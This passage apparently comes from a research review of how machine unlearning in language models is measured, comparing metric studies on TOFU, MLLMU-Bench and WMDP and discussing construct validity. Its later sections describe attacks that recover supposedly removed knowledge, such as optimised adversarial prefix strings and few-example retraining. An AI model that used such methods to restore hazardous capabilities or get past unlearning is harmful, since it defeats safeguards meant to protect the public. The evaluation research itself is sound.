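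The tester then records the probability that the unlearned model and the base model each assign to these words. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, $S$, is the largest gap between the two models' cumulative distributions of these probabilities. The tester computes it on the forget set ($S_f$) and on a validation set of similar questions that the company did not use in training ($S_v$).

The validation gap estimates how much training on the retain set changes a model's answers to questions it has never seen. Subtracting it gives the corrected gap:

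$$S_{\text{corrected}} = S_f - \min(S_v, S_f)$$

The final score is the p-value for this gap, and a high value suggests successful unlearning. Suppose $S_f$ is 0.30 and $S_v$ is 0.22, so the corrected gap is 0.08. With 400 words scored by each model, a standard two-sample test gives a p-value of about 0.15. Without the correction, the p-value would be below 10⁻¹⁵, and the model would appear to have forgotten almost nothing.

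To check the correction, the researchers drew 100 validation sets at random and compared the resulting p-values with those from a real retain model. In 200 comparisons for each base model, they found one outlier for Phi-1.5 and none for Llama-2-7B. But the comparisons covered only the original model and the retain model, so they do not cover models that fall between these two or overshoot the retain model, as real unlearned models usually do.

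The formula also has a weakness that testing those two models would not reveal. If an unlearning method damages the whole model, leaving almost no probability on any correct answer, $S_v$ will be about as large as $S_f$. The correction then removes nearly all of the gap, and the ruined model gets a p-value close to 1. Testers would need to check utility separately to catch this. The subtraction also stops at zero, which helps keep the retain model's score at a perfect 1 when small updates change its probabilities.

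None of the six unlearning methods in the paper came close to passing. For Llama-2-7B with 10% of the data to forget, the original model's p-value was about 10⁻³³ and the retain model's was 1. SimNPO did best, at about 1.4 × 10⁻³⁰, followed by gradient ascent at 7 × 10⁻³¹. SimNPO came first in five of the six combinations of base model and forget-set size. But because all six methods clearly fail, the ranking gives a developer little reason to prefer one over another. A low p-value also doesn't show whether a method forgot too little or too much, since the statistic measures the size of the gap, not its direction.

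DCUE is practical only for data added during fine-tuning. The paper argues that most deletion requests will concern such data, because pretraining data are generally public. For WMDP, the released base model already has the hazardous knowledge, so using it as the comparison would favor a model that had forgotten nothing.

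## Do the studies that test metrics agree on the best ones?

Lee, Kim and Jo repeated the metric test by Dorna and colleagues when they introduced their depth score. Among the twelve original metrics, extraction strength again came first and the faithfulness ranking hardly changed, but the overall ranking changed a lot. Chen and colleagues ran a similar test on a model that handles images and text, and found that the faithfulness ranking differed too.

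### The repeat on TOFU

Lee, Kim and Jo kept the base model, the forgetting task and the design with two pools of 30 models. For the robustness tests, they trained 150 unlearned models of their own with the same eight methods, where Dorna and colleagues had used about 400. They also changed the robustness formulas. In each cell below, the original score comes first and the repeat second:

| Metric | Faithfulness | Quantisation | Relearning | Overall |
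|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 / 0.89 | 0.95 / 0.97 | 0.68 / 0.77 | 0.85 / 0.88 |
| Exact memorisation | 0.90 / 0.82 | 0.92 / 0.98 | 0.59 / 0.61 | 0.80 / 0.78 |
| Truth ratio (knowledge version) | 0.95 / 0.95 | 0.92 / 1.00 | 0.43 / 0.23 | 0.73 / 0.54 |
| Paraphrased probability | 0.71 / 0.71 | 0.60 / 0.85 | 0.98 / 0.90 | 0.73 / 0.78 |
| Paraphrased ROUGE | 0.89 / 0.83 | 0.93 / 0.95 | 0.45 / 0.06 | 0.72 / 0.21 |
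| Probability | 0.82 / 0.82 | 0.60 / 0.92 | 0.70 / 0.64 | 0.72 / 0.79 |
| Membership inference: loss divided by compressed length | 0.92 / 0.87 | 0.56 / 0.94 | 0.59 / 0.49 | 0.71 / 0.74 |
| ROUGE | 0.79 / 0.72 | 0.93 / 0.93 | 0.48 / 0.20 | 0.70 / 0.46 |
| ROUGE under a jailbreak | 0.83 / 0.76 | 0.85 / 0.97 | 0.45 / 0.18 | 0.69 / 0.44 |
| Membership inference: Min-K% | 0.93 / 0.91 | 0.48 / 0.92 | 0.57 / 0.53 | 0.67 / 0.77 |
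| Membership inference: loss | 0.93 / 0.90 | 0.48 / 0.94 | 0.57 / 0.52 | 0.66 / 0.77 |
| Membership inference: standardised Min-K% | 0.81 / 0.82 | 0.61 / 0.88 | 0.40 / 0.43 | 0.61 / 0.68 |
| *Rank correlation between the studies* | 0.97 | 0.51 | 0.85 | 0.43 |

We calculated the last row from the published scores. In that row, the overall score agrees less well than any of the other three columns, even though it is built from them.

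The quantisation scores mostly explain the disagreement. In the original study they ranged from 0.48 to 0.95, so they had a large effect on the overall order. In the repeat they all lie between 0.85 and 1.00, so the overall order depends almost entirely on relearning. The correlation between the overall order and the relearning order is 0.97 in the repeat, compared with 0.51 in the original study. If the overall score is recalculated as the harmonic mean of faithfulness and relearning alone, the correlation between the two studies' overall orders rises from 0.43 to 0.83.

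The studies mainly disagree about how much quantisation should count against a metric. Paraphrased ROUGE fell from joint fifth to last. In the original study, it had done well on quantisation when most of the probability and membership-inference metrics had not. It lost that advantage once nearly every metric did well, and its relearning score also fell sharply.

### A formula that also penalises falls

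Lee, Kim and Jo changed the formulas because the original ones penalise a metric only when its score rises too much. Quantisation can also damage a model's writing, which lowers ROUGE even if the model knows as much as before. The original formula gives the metric full marks for that misleading fall. The replacement is

$$Q = 1 - \frac{|m_{\text{after}} - m_{\text{before}}|}{m_{\text{after}} + m_{\text{before}}}$$

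where $m$ is the metric's score for remaining knowledge. A few examples show the difference:

| Score before quantisation | Score after | Original formula | New formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

The new formula is stricter about falls but more lenient about rises. That is a drawback if the test is meant to catch hidden knowledge, since a rise after quantisation suggests that the metric had missed some. For hazardous knowledge, a score that doubles is surely more worrying than one that halves, but the new formula penalises both equally.

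The relearning formula has the same form. If $g$ is the amount by which a model's score rises during relearning, then

$$R = 1 - \frac{|g_{\text{unlearned}} - g_{\text{retain}}|}{|g_{\text{unlearned}}| + |g_{\text{retain}}|}$$

Suppose the retain model gains 0.15. An unlearned model that gains 0.30 scores 0.50 under the original formula and 0.67 under the new one. An unlearned model that gains only 0.075 scores 1 under the original formula and also 0.67 under the new one. Whenever the unlearned model recovers faster than the retain model, an original score of $r$ becomes $2r/(1+r)$, which is never lower than $r$.

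A metric may not deserve a penalty when an unlearned model recovers *more slowly* than the retain model. The metric may have failed to measure something, but the unlearning method may also have made the model harder to retrain, in which case the metric measures the change correctly.

### What the formula can't explain

The new formula alone can't explain the improved quantisation scores. It could raise an average of 0.60 under the original formula to 0.75 at most, but Probability rose from 0.60 to 0.92. The loss-based attack started at 0.48, which the new formula could raise to about 0.65 at most, but it scored 0.94 in the repeat.

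A difference between the models probably explains the rest. Dorna and colleagues restricted this test to models unlearned at the lowest learning rate. Lee, Kim and Jo describe no such restriction, and only 50 of their 150 models used that rate. If those 50 averaged 0.75 and the other 100 scored 1, the overall average would be 0.92. (The actual mix differs by metric, because both studies drop models that lost too much utility or that the metric doesn't count as unlearned.)

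The original choice of models seems better for a stress test because it concentrates on those most likely to expose a fault. The repeat is more informative about how often the fault would matter in ordinary settings. The original figures are the better guide for a developer who plans to unlearn at a low rate and then compress the model.

The filters also hide the problem that motivated the new formula. When Lee, Kim and Jo included models that a metric did not count as unlearned, ROUGE and extraction strength fell after quantisation in many of those models. With them removed, ROUGE scored 0.93, the same as in the original study.

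The collapse of the ROUGE metrics under relearning is harder to explain. Lee, Kim and Jo say that unlearned models recover their ability to write the answers much faster than the retain model learns it. If so, the new formula gives higher scores than the original, which would have given paraphrased ROUGE 0.06 or less on these models. The fall from 0.45 must then have a cause other than the change of formula. The change could be responsible only if many of the models recovered more slowly than the retain model learned, which is not the paper's explanation.

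The retain model may be one cause. An unlearned model would score 0.06 if it gained about 30 times as much as the retain model. Because ROUGE can't exceed 1, the retain model's gain would have to be roughly 0.03 or less. When the gain is that small, minor differences in it change the score a lot. For example, an unlearned model that gains 0.30 scores 0.06 if the retain model gains 0.01 and 0.18 if the retain model gains 0.03. Dorna and colleagues describe a set of retain models for this comparison, while Lee, Kim and Jo use one.

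The relearning was much the same in both studies, with one pass through the forget set at the same learning rate and batch size. But the questions may have differed. Dorna and colleagues paraphrased them for the metric test, because TOFU otherwise tests models on the exact questions they trained on. Lee, Kim and Jo don't mention paraphrasing. Such a difference could also affect the faithfulness scores, several of which are lower in the repeat.

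### What holds up

Extraction strength has the most secure ranking. It led by 0.05 in the original study and by 0.09 in the repeat, even though the two used different models and formulas. Exact memorisation and paraphrased probability also stayed near the top, although paraphrased probability came last on faithfulness both times and ranked high because of its relearning results.

The truth ratio fell from joint third to ninth, so ordinary probability would replace it in the memorisation score that Dorna and colleagues built from their top four metrics. Lee, Kim and Jo still used the original four when they ranked unlearning methods. That choice is defensible because it keeps the results comparable, and the truth ratio is still the most faithful of the twelve metrics, but their ranking relies on a metric that did poorly in their own test.

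The two studies are not very independent, because they share a benchmark, a base model, eight unlearning methods and much of the software. The correlation of 0.97 for faithfulness shows that the result is reproducible, but the metrics could still rank differently on another benchmark.

### The depth score's own result

Lee, Kim and Jo tested eight further metrics, including their own. The depth score, which measures how much of a fact the original model can recover from the unlearned model's hidden states, came first of all 20. The table sets it beside the three other internal metrics and extraction strength, the best metric that uses only the model's output:

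| Metric | Faithfulness | Quantisation | Relearning | Robustness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth score | 0.971 | 0.968 | 0.900 | 0.932 | 0.951 |
| Logit lens | 0.927 | 0.959 | 0.812 | 0.879 | 0.902 |
| Extraction strength | 0.891 | 0.970 | 0.770 | 0.859 | 0.875 |
| Fisher information | 0.712 | 0.583 | 0.946 | 0.721 | 0.716 |
| CKA | 0.648 | 0.997 | 0.013 | 0.026 | 0.051 |

The new formulas probably didn't produce the depth score's win, even though the people who designed the metric also redesigned the test. Its scores imply that it would get at least about 0.92 overall under the original formulas on the same models, assuming that relearning moved each model's score in the same direction as the retain model's. Extraction strength would need a robustness of about 0.95 to match that, well above its current 0.86.

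The depth score may also have an unfair advantage because it uses the retain model, which closely resembles some of the untaught models in the faithfulness test. But access to a retain model doesn't seem to be enough to score well. CKA, which compares the overall geometry of two models' hidden states, and the Fisher metric, which compares how sensitive their weights are to the data, both use the retain model and separate the pools poorly. Rescaling the four membership-inference attacks against the retain model didn't help either, as their faithfulness scores went from 0.82–0.91 to 0.80–0.89.

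A more serious problem is that the depth score and logit lens score only the words that state the fact, while the twelve original metrics score the whole answer, including stock phrasing. Some of the depth score's advantage over them may come from this difference rather than from looking inside the model. A version of answer probability restricted to the same words would help settle this and be much simpler to compute. Logit lens does use the same words, so its lower score is better evidence for patching, but the difference in faithfulness is only 0.044, with 30 models in each pool.

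Lee, Kim and Jo's objections to CKA and Fisher information also seem to apply to the internal tests described earlier, although those tests did not use exactly the same metrics. Lee, Kim and Jo argue that unlearning can change a model's geometry without removing knowledge, which could affect Cosma and Finke's comparison of hidden states with those of a retrained model. Lee, Kim and Jo also argue that sensitivity partly reflects how training went, which could affect Ataee and Triantafillou's measure of selectivity because it uses the same kind of weight sensitivity as Fisher information.

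A depth cutoff of 0.77 best separates the two pools, and Lee, Kim and Jo suggest it as a working standard for calling knowledge erased. Of the eight tuned models in their method ranking, only those from UNDIAL and AltPO reach it, though SimNPO comes close.

They also suggest that developers who use the depth score could skip the quantisation and relearning tests, because the score is stable under both. This seems premature, because when Song and colleagues trained models to lower J-Access, the depth score barely moved even though more of the forgotten answers came back after retraining. The cap on the score may also make it look steadier than it is, since it hides any change beyond the retain model's level.

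### A third test, with images

Chen and colleagues tested thirteen metrics on LLaVA-1.5-7B with MLLMU-Bench, following the same general design. To vary how the taught models learned the facts, they had GPT-4o paraphrase the questions and expand the answers. BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences in a model's answer also appear in the reference answer, came first:

| Metric | Faithfulness | Quantisation | Relearning | Overall |
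|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.910 | 0.998 | 0.988 | 0.950 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.870 | 0.992 | 0.964 | 0.921 |
| Truth ratio | 0.814 | 0.999 | 0.992 | 0.896 |
| KS test | 0.991 | 0.900 | 0.727 | 0.888 |
| Probability | 0.924 | 0.928 | 0.789 | 0.887 |
| Membership inference: gradient size | 0.813 | 1.000 | 0.892 | 0.873 |
| Membership inference: loss | 0.813 | 0.988 | 0.703 | 0.817 |
| Membership inference: loss divided by compressed length | 0.826 | 0.985 | 0.623 | 0.793 |
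| JS distance | 0.934 | 0.697 | 0.681 | 0.793 |
| Fill-in-the-blank accuracy | 0.626 | 0.995 | 0.978 | 0.766 |
| Membership inference: Min-K% | 0.816 | 0.959 | 0.555 | 0.755 |
| Classification accuracy | 0.604 | 0.978 | 0.930 | 0.740 |
| Membership inference: standardised Min-K% | 0.586 | 0.753 | 0.297 | 0.493 |

The KS test and JS distance measure how far a model's scores are from the retain model's, which may help explain why they separate the pools so well.

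Seven of these metrics also appear in both TOFU studies. The rank correlations across those seven, again calculated from the published scores, are:

| Studies compared | Faithfulness | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| Dorna and colleagues; Lee, Kim and Jo | 0.98 | −0.04 |
| Dorna and colleagues; Chen and colleagues | −0.32 | 0.64 |
| Lee, Kim and Jo; Chen and colleagues | −0.40 | −0.39 |

With seven metrics, only the 0.98 correlation is clearly more than chance. The negative faithfulness correlations come mostly from ROUGE and probability, which are near the bottom of the seven on TOFU and at the top on MLLMU-Bench. Four of the other five metrics are within 0.013 of each other on MLLMU-Bench, so their order there means very little.

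ROUGE may do better on MLLMU-Bench than on TOFU because of how the benchmarks phrase their answers. On TOFU, a model can match much of an answer's wording without knowing the fact, while MLLMU-Bench may have fewer stock phrases to match. Chen and colleagues warn that the success of BLEU and ROUGE may depend on how closely the model's wording follows the reference answer. Both metrics could do worse on a model that knows a fact but words it differently.

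The high robustness scores need even more caution. Chen and colleagues apply the quantisation formula to a score for forgetting, whereas the TOFU studies apply it to a score for remaining knowledge. If remaining knowledge rises from 0.10 to 0.20, the original TOFU formula gives 0.10/0.20, or 0.50. On the forgetting scale, the same change is a fall from 0.90 to 0.80, which gives 0.80/0.90, or 0.89. This choice is probably a large part of why eleven of the thirteen metrics score 0.90 or more on quantisation.

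There may also have been little knowledge for relearning to recover. In their comparison of unlearning methods, the original model scored 38.8% on the forget set's classification questions and the retain model scored 36.7%, with ROUGE-L scores of 0.242 and 0.207. If the models in the metric test learned the facts as weakly, relearning would reveal little hidden knowledge on any metric. That would also help explain why fill-in-the-blank and classification accuracy are so robust and so bad at telling taught models from untaught ones.

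Chen and colleagues did not apply these results in their own ranking of unlearning methods. They list BLEU among their forgetting measures, but their Forget Quality formula omits it and includes both kinds of accuracy. They also did not test extraction strength or exact memorisation, so their study is not evidence for or against the most consistent finding from TOFU.

Like Dorna and colleagues, they tried probing but left it out of the metric test. On their linear probes, the original model got a forgetting score of 0.993 at one layer, although it had not unlearned anything, and the retain model got 0.984.

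### Could anyone run this test on hazardous knowledge?

None of the three studies tested metrics on WMDP, where the main obstacle is finding models for the untaught pool. The off-the-shelf model already has much of the hazardous knowledge, so every model fine-tuned from it belongs in the taught pool. Unlearned models can't fill the untaught pool, because the metric is supposed to measure whether they still have the knowledge.

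Teaching a model invented hazardous facts would avoid this, but it would again test metrics on fine-tuned knowledge, which Chew and colleagues found much easier to unlearn than pretrained knowledge.

The alternative is to use two otherwise identical models, one pretrained on data with the hazardous text filtered out and the other on the unfiltered data. Researchers could fine-tune each in many ways to build two varied pools with fairly little compute. As on TOFU, some of the models without the hazardous knowledge should be trained on something similar but harmless, such as ordinary biology or wrong answers to the hazardous questions. Otherwise a metric could score well just by detecting that the filtered model is worse at biology in general.

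Such a test would be weaker than the one on TOFU. All the models in a pool would come from a single pretraining run, so a metric might separate the pools by an accidental difference between the two runs. The taught models would also know only part of the material. Llama-3-8B, for example, answers about two-thirds of WMDP's biology questions correctly, and some of those answers are guesses. Testers would need to focus on questions that the unfiltered model answers reliably and the filtered one doesn't. The filtered model's accuracy would also show what a model trained without the hazardous text scores, which may not be 25%.

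A filtered model could also serve as the retain model in the relearning test, but it would probably not work for the depth score, the metric that did best on TOFU. The original and retain models on TOFU come from the same base model, so hidden states from one still work in the other. Two models pretrained separately may represent the same facts quite differently. Patching states from one into the other could then ruin its predictions whether or not any knowledge was missing, leaving the depth score without a usable baseline.

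The closest evidence so far on WMDP's usual score is the result for classification accuracy on MLLMU-Bench. Accuracy scored 0.604, which means it put about 40% of the pairs of taught and untaught models in the wrong order. That is a poor result, but it could be due as much to weak learning on that benchmark as to the metric.

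## What does disagreement say about what is being measured?

Nobody can directly observe how much a model has forgotten, just as nobody can directly observe a person's anxiety to check a questionnaire against it. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, call a hidden quality like this a construct. A test has construct validity to the extent that its scores reflect the construct it is meant to measure.

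Two tests of the same construct should correlate. Cronbach and Meehl point out that if they don't, the low correlation can't show why. Either test could be bad, or there may be no single construct for both to measure. So the conflict between memorisation and privacy scores on TOFU doesn't by itself discredit either score.

### Agreement can mislead too

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, argue that measures of the same property should agree even when they use different methods (convergent validity), and that measures of different properties should not agree too closely (discriminant validity).

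They give several examples of agreement that came from the measurement method. In a 1920 study, ratings of teachers' intelligence and voice quality correlated at 0.63, which is hard to believe unless the raters' general impressions affected both. In an experiment with rats, activity-wheel measures of hunger and thirst correlated at 0.87. Each measure correlated about as highly with itself on a retest (0.83 and 0.92), so the wheel barely distinguished the two drives.

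Their remedy is to measure at least two properties with at least two methods each and compare all the correlations. For unlearning, researchers could test hazardous knowledge and general ability with both multiple-choice and written questions. The highest correlations should be between the two tests of the same property. If the two written tests agree more closely with each other than with their multiple-choice counterparts, the shared format probably explains the agreement. This could easily happen, since a model that writes gibberish fails every written test.

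The three ways of detecting leaked answers discussed earlier agreed almost perfectly, but they all scored the same written text. Campbell and Fiske would count that as closer to reliability, the agreement between very similar methods, than to validity. The correlation between the depth score and J-Access is lower, but it is better evidence of validity because the two tests examine hidden states in quite different ways.

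*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) expresses these ideas with a latent factor model, which treats each score as a mixture of hidden quantities and error. A version with two hidden quantities shows how damage to a model can distort a correlation. Let $F$ be the knowledge removed and $D$ the general damage, and suppose that they are uncorrelated and that all the quantities are standardised:

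$$x_j = a_j F + b_j D + e_j, \qquad \text{corr}(x_1, x_2) = a_1 a_2 + b_1 b_2$$

Two metrics can disagree even when both reflect forgetting, and they can agree when neither does. Suppose both scores reflect forgetting ($a_1 = a_2 = 0.6$), but damage raises one ($b_1 = 0.7$) and lowers the other ($b_2 = -0.7$). Their correlation is $a_1a_2 + b_1b_2 = 0.36 - 0.49 = -0.13$. If instead neither score reflects forgetting ($a_1 = a_2 = 0$) but damage raises both ($b_1 = b_2 = 0.8$), their correlation is 0.64.

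Cronbach and Meehl describe the first case and add that researchers can test this explanation if they have a separate measure of one of the hidden quantities. Separating the quantities statistically is difficult. *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, a recent paper on Campbell and Fiske's framework, says that the standard statistical models often have convergence problems and don't always distinguish clearly between trait and measurement method. Eight unlearning methods would be far too few to fit such a model, though several hundred unlearned models might be enough.

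Weak validity is a common problem in language-model testing. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks. Of the benchmark papers, 78.2% defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. About half of the papers (53.4%) gave evidence of construct validity, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These percentages are approximate because reviewers who coded the same papers agreed only moderately.

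### Three goals under one name

"Unlearning" has a contested definition too. It can refer to at least three goals:

- Matching the retain model: the unlearned model should behave as if it had never trained on the forget set.
- Withholding the output: the system should not reveal the target information, whatever the model knows.
- Lacking the capability: nobody should be able to get the model to do the dangerous thing, even with some effort.

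Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs*, want to reserve the word for the goal of matching the retain model. They define it in terms of distributions, since training is random and retraining twice gives two different models. One common version says that for any set of outcomes $S$,

$$\Pr[\Theta' \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[\Theta_R \in S] + \delta$$

and that the same holds with the two models swapped. Here $\Theta'$ is the unlearned model, $\Theta_R$ is the retain model, and $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are small constants. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and $\delta$ is negligible, no outcome can be more than about 11% likelier for one model than for the other.

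Yoon, Jun and No describe most other goals as policy-defined, because someone has to decide what the model should not say or do. For example, if a developer wants a model to forget bomb-making, the training data doesn't determine whether that covers only step-by-step instructions or some ordinary chemistry as well. Withholding and lacking are both policy-defined goals, but they differ because a filter can withhold an answer without changing what the model can do.

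The goals can favour different models. Suppose a company has to delete a pirated chemistry textbook from its training data, but the same facts appear in other books that it may use. A retain model would still answer most questions about the chemistry, so a model that answers them meets the goal of matching the retain model but fails to withhold the output or remove the capability. A model that refuses all the questions withholds the output but still has the capability. A model that has lost the chemistry no longer has the capability. Neither of these two models matches the retain model.

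The conflict can also go in the opposite direction. Yoon, Jun and No imagine a model that became better at mathematics by training on worked solutions that its developer had no right to use. The model could withhold the output by refusing to repeat those solutions, but to match the retain model it would also have to lose whatever general skill it gained from them.

The same paper explains what four benchmarks measure. In one of them, RWKU (Real World Knowledge Unlearning), models must forget 200 celebrities. According to Thaker and colleagues, RWKU has 13,131 questions.

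| Benchmark | How it scores forgetting | Closest goal |
|---|---|---|
| TOFU | Forget quality, a comparison with the retain model | Matching the retain model |
| TOFU without a retain model, as in some later studies | Failure to reproduce the answer | Withholding the output |
| MUSE | Privacy leakage, relative to the retain model | Matching the retain model |
| MUSE | ROUGE on forget-set text, where lower counts as better | Withholding the output |
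| RWKU | Questions, membership inference and adversarial prompts, with no retain model | Withholding the output |
| WMDP | Accuracy on hazardous questions | Lacking the capability |

MUSE scores methods on two goals, so its metrics can disagree without any being faulty. What WMDP measures is less clear than the table suggests. Yoon, Jun and No say it measures suppression of a capability, but low accuracy could mean either that the model has lost the capability or that it still has it but no longer picks the right multiple-choice answer.

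The appropriate goal depends on the use. Ren and colleagues suggest that data-protection law may require real removal, while suppressing the output may be enough for harmful knowledge. Suppression does seem to be enough when users can reach the model only through a company's servers. If the weights are public, an attacker can retrain the model or remove its filter, so the developer needs to remove the capability itself. Thaker and colleagues found that most unlearning papers don't specify what kind of attacker the method is meant to withstand, which makes their goal hard to identify.

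Yoon, Jun and No accept that a phrase such as "behaviour unlearning" could work instead of a new term if authors tie it to a specific guarantee. The guarantee matters much more than the name for comparing methods.

### Sorting the disagreements

Some of the conflicts in earlier sections are not disagreements between metrics. Dorna and colleagues gave AltPO a very low privacy score and Lee, Kim and Jo gave it a very high one, but they tuned the method differently, so both scores could be right for the models they tested.

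When two metrics score the same models, there are three main explanations for a disagreement. The metrics may serve different goals, they may serve the same goal but measure it badly, or the gaps between methods may be too small to rank. The table sorts some of the earlier results, though two of them don't fit neatly:

| Disagreement | Likely explanation | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Memorisation and privacy scores on TOFU | Different goals | The correlation turns positive when both scores use the retain model as the target |
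| Two maths tests of NPO, one multiple-choice and one written | Poor measurement | NPO nearly ties with RMU on one and scores zero on the other |
| Logit lens and patching on the same IdkDPO answer | Poor measurement | The later layers can still use a fact that logit lens misses |
| Forget quality and the model's actual answers after gradient ascent | Poor measurement | The score improved while the model still repeated answers word for word |
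| Order of RMU and UNDIAL on privacy (0.50 and 0.48) | Gap too small | A second training run could reverse it |
| Membership inference and depth for UNDIAL | Probably different goals | Depth ignores over-unlearning, but nobody has confirmed that UNDIAL over-unlearned |
| NPO and RMU on written WMDP answers | Unclear | NPO's gibberish scores zero whatever the model knows |

It makes sense to check for small gaps first, by training each method several times with different random seeds. Campbell and Fiske warn that noisy measures correlate poorly even when they measure the same thing. The standard formula for this is

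$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \sqrt{R_1 R_2}$$

where $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the reliabilities of the two metrics, meaning how well each one's scores correlate with its own scores on a repeat. If both reliabilities are 0.6, two metrics that measure exactly the same property will correlate at only about 0.6. A narrow range of scores also lowers correlations. Pan and Wang's seven unlearned models had nearly identical scores on WMDP's biology questions, so almost any other metric would appear to disagree with that ranking.

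To find out whether two metrics serve different goals, researchers can test them on models that are ideal for one goal but not for another. The retain model is ideal for matching. The original model behind a perfect filter is ideal for withholding, but it still has all the knowledge. The filtered model would get the best possible ROUGE score, while a membership-inference attack on the underlying weights would find as much evidence of training as it would without the filter. Metrics that disagree about such clear cases will probably disagree about real methods for the same reason.

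A test measures knowledge poorly if its score changes when the knowledge doesn't, or the reverse. Moving the correct answers to option D doesn't change what a model knows, so the jump in GradDiff's unlearning score after that change must be a fault in the test. Comparing the pools of taught and untaught models checks the reverse case, whether the score changes when the knowledge does. Cronbach and Meehl describe a similar check from psychology, in which a scale of attitudes toward the church had to give different scores to churchgoers and other people.

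When metrics disagree about hazardous knowledge, it is harder to tell whether they measure different goals or measure poorly, because WMDP has no retain model. Researchers can still repeat training runs, change the question format and test a filtered version of the original model.

### Can a test teach the model?

Relearning and adversarial prompts may not get around these problems. The case for them is that knowledge recovered with so little help must have been in the model all along. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, arguing that the retraining or the prompt may itself supply the information.

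Feng and colleagues first examined TOFU, writing 2,000 multiple-choice questions, ten for each fictitious author. They trained Phi-1.5, which came out before the benchmark and so can't have already learned about its authors, on 100, 200 or 500 of the questions and tested it on others. Accuracy on the unseen questions rose significantly, even though facts about one invented author shouldn't help answer questions about another. Feng and colleagues conclude that TOFU contains spurious patterns that carry over from the retain set to the forget set. A tester who retrains an unlearned model on retained authors could mistake this gain for recovered knowledge.

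They also examined Enhanced GCG, an attack that searches for a string of 100 tokens to put in front of every question. In earlier work, it had raised an unlearned model's accuracy to about 55% on WMDP's biology questions. Feng and colleagues estimate how much information that takes, with about 1,300 questions and 2 bits for each choice among four options, and compare it with how much the string can hold, given a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens:

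$$1300 \times 2 \times 0.55 \approx 1430 \text{ bits} \qquad\qquad 100 \times \log_2 32000 \approx 1500 \text{ bits}$$

So the string has more than enough room to encode the answers. Guessing already gets 25%, so an accuracy of 55% needs only about 0.29 bits per question, or 380 bits in total. But having enough room doesn't show that the string contains the answers. The attackers optimised it on fewer than ten questions, whose correct letters amount to less than 20 bits.

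Feng and colleagues trained a small Llama model on the WMDP biology test until it overfitted, then used seven questions to optimise a string on that model. When they put the string before every question given to an ordinary copy of Llama, its accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%, or roughly 177 more correct answers.

They take this as evidence that a prompt can inject knowledge about the forget set. The string might instead have made the model better at choosing a letter, which would bring out knowledge it already had. A tester could separate these explanations by optimising a second string on a copy of the model that had not been trained on the test. If that string worked just as well, the overfitted model's knowledge would not explain the result.

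The paper's results on answer format give some support to the letter-choosing explanation. With an Enhanced GCG string, accuracy was 53.9% when the tester compared the probabilities of the four letters, but only 26.3% when the tester checked the written answers. Similarly, retraining restored accuracy when the tester scored letters, but much less when the tester scored the probability of each option's full text, especially for NPO.

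Cronbach and Meehl discuss a similar case, coaching pupils for mental tests. A pupil's test score should rise if coaching also improves their schoolwork, but if coaching improves only the score, the test is a poor measure of ability. By that standard, the string looks more like coaching for multiple-choice tests than a way to recover or add knowledge of biology.

Retraining can also fail to reveal knowledge that remains in a model. Feng and colleagues applied NPO to one model using multiple-choice questions and RMU to another using full documents, then retrained each model on both kinds of material. Recovery generally needed fewer examples when the retraining format matched the unlearning format, so a tester who picks the wrong format may conclude too soon that the knowledge is gone.

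Their last experiment uses a test that leaves less room for teaching. The adversarial compression ratio compares the length of a text $y$ with that of the shortest prompt $x^*$ that makes the model produce it:

$$\text{ACR} = \frac{|y|}{|x^*|}$$

If a 5-token prompt produces a 20-token passage, the ratio is 4, and the prompt is probably too short to have supplied the passage. Feng and colleagues adapted this idea to 100 questions from each WMDP subject, counting a success when a short enough string produced the correct answer. They compared the original Zephyr-7B with its NPO and RMU versions:

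| Task | RMU | NPO |
|---|---|---|
| Correct letter beats the other three | Slightly fewer successes than the original model | Slightly fewer |
| Correct letter beats every other token | Far fewer | Far fewer |
| Model writes out the correct answer | Fewer on biology and cybersecurity | Often more than the original model |

On the written task, NPO looks worse than no unlearning, while on the other two it looks about as effective as RMU. Fan, Wang and colleagues found that NPO did better than RMU on written answers, but they used a different model and no adversarial string. Which method looks better therefore depends on more than whether the model has to write.

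Feng and colleagues propose that tests should add as little information as possible and reflect how people will use the model. They acknowledge that they studied only a few unlearning methods and academic benchmarks, and they present the results as proof that these flaws exist. The experiments support that claim but don't show how often the flaws change a verdict.

Their argument has some good answers. Yoon, Jun and No recommend comparing any recovery with that of a retrained model, which would learn just as much from spurious patterns. Dorna and colleagues' relearning test already makes this comparison on TOFU. The comparison isn't available on WMDP, but fine-tuning on unrelated tasks can partly replace it, and this restored much of NPO's accuracy there.

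The amount of training matters too. Feng and colleagues cite a case in which an RMU model's accuracy on WMDP's biology questions rose from 29.9% to 62.4% after retraining on five retain-set examples, close to the original model's 64.4%. Five examples can't contain the answers to hundreds of other questions. Their TOFU experiment, which did show spurious learning, used at least 100 examples.

How much the objection matters also depends on the goal of unlearning. A company that has to show it deleted someone's data needs to know whether the model kept the knowledge or learned it from the test. When the goal is to remove hazardous knowledge, a model is dangerous if a few harmless examples restore the capability, whether or not the knowledge survived unlearning. An attack that works only because the attacker already has the answers is much less worrying.

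### When disagreement is harmless

One objection to most of this section is that metrics should be expected to disagree, because successful unlearning has several parts and a method can do well on one and badly on another. Bean and colleagues found that 61.2% of the benchmarks they reviewed measured something with several components, and they recommend measuring each component separately. Campbell and Fiske's reasoning also supports this objection. If forgetting and utility scores always ranked methods the same way, at least one of them would be redundant or wrong.

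This is a good reason to report separate scores for memorisation, privacy and utility, but it doesn't apply when two metrics are meant to measure the same part of unlearning. Logit lens and patching are both meant to find facts in a model's hidden states, so if they disagree about a single answer, at least one of them is wrong about it. Nor does it justify a metric that fails on a clear case, such as a forgetting score that improves while the model recites the text it was supposed to forget.

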